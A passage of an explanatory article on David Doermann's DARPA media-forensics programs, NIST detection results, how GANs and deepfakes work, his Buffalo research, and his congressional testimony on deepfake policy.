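The test sets changed from year to year, so small differences in scores mean little. Video detection still clearly improved, but systems remained poor at marking the altered parts. The best video system reached 0.99 in 2020 when it had access to the file's metadata. Metadata is unreliable evidence, though, because websites often strip or rewrite it when someone uploads a video.

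A system with an AUC of about 0.8 can also produce mostly false alarms when few images are manipulated. In NIST's 2020 results, the runner-up for images, with an AUC of 0.81, found 43.6% of manipulated images when it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones. If an agency ran this system on a million images, of which 1% were manipulated, it would find 4,360 of the 10,000 fakes and also flag 49,500 genuine images, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. A system like this can help analysts decide which images to check first, but they still have to check the images themselves.

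Tracing an image's relatives went better. NIST scored each reconstructed family tree by how far its images and links overlapped with the true ones:

similarity = 2 × (correct images + correct links) / (all images and links in both trees)

Suppose the true tree has four images and three links. A program that returns a tree of the same size, with three images and two links correct, scores 2 × 5/14, or 0.71. The best average score in 2018 was 0.57. When the task was only to find the related images among a million, the best system had 90% of them in its first 300 results.

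### Generative adversarial networks and deepfakes

When Doermann planned MediFor, forgers mostly worked by hand in programs such as Photoshop. Two deep-learning techniques then automated much of the work.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D looks at an image and estimates the probability that it is real. Training uses one quantity, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower:

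V = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

Suppose D gives real images a probability of 0.9 and fakes 0.1. V is then log 0.9 + log 0.9, or about −0.21 with natural logarithms. As G improves, D becomes less able to tell real images from fakes. If D can do no better than assign 0.5 to every image, V falls to about −1.39.

A forger can use a forensic detector as the discriminator in a GAN and train the generator to get past it. In some of NIST's 2018 images, a GAN had already disguised the traces left by the camera.

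Deepfakes are images, videos or voice recordings that deep learning has generated or altered to appear real. The original face-swapping software used autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it. One encoder learns to compress the faces of two people, A and B, into descriptions of features such as pose and expression. A separate decoder for each person learns to rebuild that person's face. Encoding a frame of A and rebuilding it with B's decoder produces B's face with A's expression. Repeating this for every frame makes a video.

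The order of events shows what Doermann could have known when he designed the program:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | Doermann joins DARPA |
| June 2014 | Ian Goodfellow and others publish the paper that introduced GANs |
| September 2015 | DARPA publishes the call for MediFor |
| 2016 | MediFor begins |
| Late 2017 | The first deepfake face-swapping software appears online |
| March 2018 | NIST's evaluation includes a GAN challenge |
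| April 2018 | Doermann leaves DARPA |

GANs existed before MediFor, but their early images were far worse than what a person could make with ordinary editing software. Doermann told Congress that GANs had improved faster than expected. He also said he had designed the program to address both current and evolving kinds of manipulation, rather than around a "point solution", his term for a detector that works on only one kind.

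MediFor responded quickly to deepfakes. Lee and colleagues believed that their GAN challenge was the first in any media forensics evaluation, and it came within months of the first deepfake software. The best systems had an AUC of 0.79 on images and 0.74 on video, though Lee and colleagues advise caution about these results. Many of the fakes also contained ordinary edits, such as changes in color balance, so a detector could have succeeded without recognizing the GAN-generated content.

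The 2020 results have the same weakness. Of 24 image operations, filling in an area with a GAN was the seventh easiest to detect but the hardest to locate. The detectors may have been reacting partly to other edits in the same pictures. Among ten video operations, deepfake face swaps were the third hardest to detect.

### From MediFor to Semantic Forensics

Turek managed MediFor after Doermann left, and by September 2019 he also ran its successor, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor). DARPA (2019) planned for SemaFor to assemble the evidence from its algorithms into an explanation that analysts could follow.

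SemaFor covered text and audio as well as images and video. A news story might pair a genuine photograph with grammatical text that doesn't match it, and checking the pixels would not reveal the mismatch. DARPA's *Semantic Forensics* explains that the defender has an advantage because a forger must get every such detail right, while a detector may need to find only one mistake. The program also aimed to identify the person or organization behind a fake (attribution) and to judge whether its purpose was malicious (characterization). Both are hard to determine from the media alone. For example, a parody and a smear can use the same face swap for different purposes.

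DARPA chose Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley to lead the four research teams, which built partly on MediFor's work (DARPA, 2021). Doermann probably returned to the subject as one of the researchers. His CV lists a DARPA grant through SRI from August 2020 to August 2024 to find "intent and semantic evidence" in multimedia.

By March 2024, when DARPA (2024) called on companies, media organizations and policymakers to help put the tools to use, Wil Corvey was managing SemaFor. The program released a catalog of open-source tools and started a series of public challenges on AI-generated media, both described in DARPA's *What is Semantic Forensics?*

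In March 2025, DARPA agreed with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety organization UL Research Institutes, to continue the research, as it announced in *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). Two months later, the agency chose the company Aptima to turn the technology into products, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*.

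## What has he done at Buffalo, and what has he told Congress about deepfakes?

Doermann left DARPA in April 2018, and that September the University at Buffalo announced him as the first director of its new Artificial Intelligence Institute. He led it for five years and then took over the computer science department. He testified to Congress about deepfakes in June 2019 and November 2023, and by the second hearing he had much less faith in detection.

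### The institute and the department

The University at Buffalo set up the institute to combine what machines do well, such as taking in and recalling large amounts of information, with human reasoning and judgment. It was to begin with medicine, including treatments customized to the patient, and autonomous systems. It was also to study the social and economic effects of AI. The university had hired 20 AI specialists in the previous three years, so Doermann's task was largely to bring existing work together.

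In November 2021 the university merged the institute with its Institute for Computational and Data Sciences to form the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science (IAD), with Doermann as director. According to *UB forms Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* (Nealon, 2021), IAD would bring together laboratories from across the university and offer new courses, certificates and master's degrees. From 2019 to 2023, Doermann also directed a master's program in AI for the engineering school.

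D'Iorio (2023) reports in *Xiong to lead Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science* that Jinjun Xiong, a former IBM researcher, succeeded Doermann at IAD on October 1, 2023. Siwei Lyu, who specializes in detecting deepfakes, followed on January 1, 2026. D'Iorio quotes a university vice president who credits Doermann with making IAD a pillar of the university's research ambitions. That claim is hard to check against results. Dinki (2026), in *Lyu named director of Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science*, counts more than 200 faculty members working on over 500 projects that involve AI, but those figures are for the whole university and come more than two years after Doermann left the post.

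Doermann became interim chair of computer science and engineering when he left IAD. University at Buffalo's *Here is how we empower new leaders* lists him as one of four professors the engineering school appointed as chairs in 2023–24. The department has over 60 faculty members and more than 3,500 students.

He also represented the SUNY system on the governor's commission on AI, robotics and automation from 2019 to 2021, and joined a SUNY task force on AI in 2023. The university credits that task force with helping bring Empire AI, a statewide computing consortium then worth $400 million, to Buffalo.

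### Research since 2018

Much of Doermann's recent research is about neural networks themselves, including how to make them small enough to run on a phone or camera. A network with 25 million weights takes up 100 MB if it stores each weight as a 32-bit number. The most extreme form of compression keeps only the sign of each weight, which takes one bit, and reduces the network to about 3 MB. Each group of weights then shares one scaling factor, typically their average size:

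0.5, −0.3, 0.1, −0.7 → 0.4 × (+1, −1, +1, −1)

This loses precision (0.1 has become 0.4), so researchers have to train the network in ways that make up for it. Doermann has worked on one-bit networks with Baochang Zhang of Beihang University in Beijing, a regular co-author.

*Federated Learning via Input-Output Collaborative Distillation* (2024), among the latest papers in Doermann's CV, deals with training on private data. He wrote it with his former doctoral student Xuan Gong and others. Three hospitals, for example, might want a single network that reads scans but be unable to share their patients' images. In federated learning, each hospital trains a network on its own scans, and a central computer combines what the networks have learned. Most methods do this by repeatedly exchanging the networks' weights, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct private images from them.

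Gong and colleagues' system instead generates artificial images, has the local networks classify them, and trains a central network to reproduce the combined answers. For example, if the three hospitals' networks gave tumor probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, a plain average would train the central network to output 0.7. Because the hospitals may have very different patients, the system looks for artificial images on which the local networks broadly agree but each still contributes something of its own. The hospitals don't need a shared pool of real images.

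Doermann has also continued his work on documents. *Chart Mining* (2021), a survey he wrote with Kenny Davila and others, covers programs that recover the data behind a published chart. A program has to find the axes, read their labels and convert positions into values. If 0 is at pixel row 400 and 50 is at row 200, a bar that ends at row 280 has the value (400 − 280) / (400 − 200) × 50 = 30. If the program misreads one axis label, every value it calculates is wrong.

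His work on video includes supervising a 2023 thesis on predicting human actions and movement. Two National Science Foundation grants funded work on faked faces, one on deepfakes (2020–2021) and the other on high-resolution face morphs (2021–2023). A morph blends photographs of two people so that face recognition software may match it to either of them. If one of them gets a passport with the morph, the other may be able to travel on it. According to the CV, the morphs were for evaluation, so the project presumably produced them for others to test their detectors on.

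Doermann kept his ties to DARPA. Besides the multimedia project with SRI from 2020 to 2024, he was a member from 2021 to 2025 of the agency's Information Science and Technology (ISAT) study group, which recommends new research directions. At the time of his first testimony, he was also a technical advisor to Amber Video, a San Francisco startup that worked on authenticating video. He held that role from August 2018 to August 2021.

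### The 2019 testimony

Doermann testified before the House Intelligence Committee on June 13, 2019, alongside Jack Clark of OpenAI, law professor Danielle Citron, and disinformation researcher Clint Watts. A doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had recently drawn millions of views in 48 hours. It was a crude manual edit rather than a deepfake.

Doermann told the committee that single-purpose tools could reliably detect deepfakes made with particular programs. He expected detection to get harder, because forgers had concentrated on fooling the eye and had not yet tried to cover their traces. Simply compressing a video could destroy much of the evidence.

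Representative Terri Sewell asked how long it took to check a video. Doermann said he could tell with high confidence whether a single video was fake, and that with the right hardware this would take 15 or 20 minutes. The difficulty was doing it at scale. At 15 minutes each, a million videos would take 250,000 machine-hours, so a platform that received that many a day would need about 10,400 machines running around the clock (this calculation is not Doermann's).

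His confidence about single videos is hard to reconcile with MediFor's 2018 tests, in which even the best system did little better than guessing on video without metadata. He may have been thinking of deepfakes made with known software, or of a fuller investigation that also looks for the original footage. Later in the hearing he accepted that experts would be unable to resolve some cases even after trying everything, and that each side would then argue its case as in court.

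He wanted platforms to run detectors on videos before they appeared, rather than waiting for someone to question them. Human reviewers would then start with a report on each item. Companies could also share the signatures of known fakes, as they do with malware, so that once one platform identified a fake, the others could recognize it.

He saw no reason posts had to appear instantly, since broadcasters delay live programs by 7 or 15 seconds. A delay that short would not leave time for a 15-minute analysis, but it would be enough to match a video against known fakes or to run a much faster and probably less accurate detector.

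Doermann wanted platforms to add a warning to any manipulated material they left up. He disliked the idea of a green checkmark for authentic content because nearly everything online has been cropped, compressed or adjusted. He preferred a report on what had changed, like the one planned for MediFor.

He also wanted individuals and reporters to have their own tools, and imagined a button beside every video that would gather what was known about it. He described seeing a surreal picture of a storm in Maryland and assuming it came from somewhere else. A reverse image search showed that it was genuine and had been taken very close to his home. He said most people wouldn't think to check.

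### Objections at the hearing

Citron did not believe that platforms could filter out deepfakes in advance, then or later in the arms race between forgers and detectors. She wanted them to act once someone reported a fake or it began to spread widely. US law protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post, and Citron proposed keeping that protection only for companies with reasonable moderation practices. She supported labels but thought they were inadequate for some defamatory fakes, because people may believe a fake despite its label.

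Citron said that platforms should have taken the Pelosi video down. Representative Jim Himes, who was worried about free speech, asked what would then happen to satire of politicians. His objection applies less to Doermann, who was willing to leave such material up with a warning. But someone would still have to decide what counts as deceptive, and Representative Chris Stewart complained that fact-checkers often insert their own opinions.

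Stewart also asked whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open source. Doermann talked mainly about detection. He said DARPA had deliberately made MediFor's research open because users needed the tools and adversaries would learn the techniques anyway. He added that making and detecting fakes rely on the same deep-learning technology. Stewart accepted this "with some hesitation", mostly because he agreed that adversaries would get access regardless.

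Doermann acknowledged in 2023 that every time researchers released a detection tool, adversaries could use AI to cover up the traces it looked for. But if researchers kept the tools secret, the reporters and members of the public he wanted to help couldn't use them.

### What changed by 2023

Doermann testified a second time on November 8, 2023, before a House Oversight subcommittee. The congressman who introduced him called him director of the AI institute, although Xiong had taken over five weeks earlier. In the hearing record, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024), Doermann says that detecting and removing fakes is no longer a solution by itself. When asked whether AI could identify deepfakes, he answered, "Not reliably enough", and put the accuracy at perhaps 85%.

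Even 99.9% accuracy might not be enough for a large platform. A service that checked 100 million genuine uploads a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. Doermann made the same point about false alarms, though this example is not his. He also thought platforms had little reason to act as long as fakes brought in clicks and the law did not hold the companies responsible.

He therefore urged Congress to pass laws against the misuse of deepfakes and to strengthen privacy and consent laws so that nobody could use a person's face or voice without permission. He also asked for media literacy in schools, more research funding and more cooperation from technology companies. In 2019 he had mostly addressed the platforms, and had twice told committee members either that he was not a lawyer or that the time for treating platforms as publishers had passed.

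The 2019 hearing was largely about elections and national security, but in 2023 the members kept returning to a New Jersey high school where boys had circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. Doermann suggested searching for the original footage behind a sexual deepfake video, or identifying the face and checking for consent before the video spread. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organization WITNESS, pointed out that proving a sexual image fake often doesn't matter, because the image harms the victim either way. That is a strong argument for Doermann's turn toward consent laws, since a law can prohibit the image whether or not viewers believe it.

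Doermann was doubtful about requiring creators to label their deepfakes. He said people willing to make abusive images would ignore such a rule and could forge metadata and even camera fingerprints. His 2019 proposal avoids part of this problem because platforms would add the warning, but they would first have to detect the fake.

In 2019, Doermann said the race against manipulators might never be won. In his 2023 written statement he went further, saying of the harm that "this is a race we will likely never win". He was more hopeful in person, closing his opening remarks by saying that people were smart enough to solve the problems they had created.

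He spoke only briefly about wider risks from AI. When Representative Gerald Connolly asked what DARPA should fund, he said that large language models could not explain their decisions and that people trusted them too readily, and he called for more research on trust and safety.

### How his forecasts and proposals have fared

In his written statement for the 2019 hearing, Doermann said that untrained viewers already found the best fakes practically indistinguishable from real content, and that trained viewers would soon be unable to tell them apart either. He gave no date, but by 2026 there was good evidence that he was right. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, one of the best-known experts in media forensics, no longer trusts his own eyes. Farid also said that deepfakes were evading detection tools he had built, which supports Doermann's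 other forecast, that existing detectors would become less effective.

One expert's experience is not a controlled test, and some fakes are still easy to spot. But AI-generated faces can look more realistic than photographs of actual people, as University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear "hyperreal." These brain scans may explain why* (2026) describes. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, from October 2026, Farid's rough estimate is that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. Even a much lower share would be a serious problem for the manual checks that Doermann thought inadequate in 2019.

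Several of his proposals now have counterparts in law, although others had also called for them and most of the laws are narrower than he wanted. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act covers the New Jersey case but not a fake video of a politician taking a bribe, and it does not require platforms to screen, delay or label users' posts.

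Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) addresses consent by protecting a person's voice as well as their image, but only under that state's law. The European Union's AI Act (2024) addresses labels by requiring disclosure of deepfakes, with a lighter requirement for evident satire and art, which partly addresses Himes's concern. California passed a law adding media literacy to its school curriculum in October 2023, a month before Doermann recommended doing so. Congress had also passed the IOGAN Act of 2020, which directed federal agencies to support research on detecting GAN-generated media.

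His wish for tools that anyone can use has partly come true. Lyu's laboratory at Buffalo runs the DeepFake-o-Meter, and by January 2026 people had used it more than 27,000 times to check photos and videos. California's AI Transparency Act (2024) requires the companies behind large image, video and audio generators to offer the public a free detection tool. But each of these tools is another point solution, because it is only required to recognize content from its own company's system.
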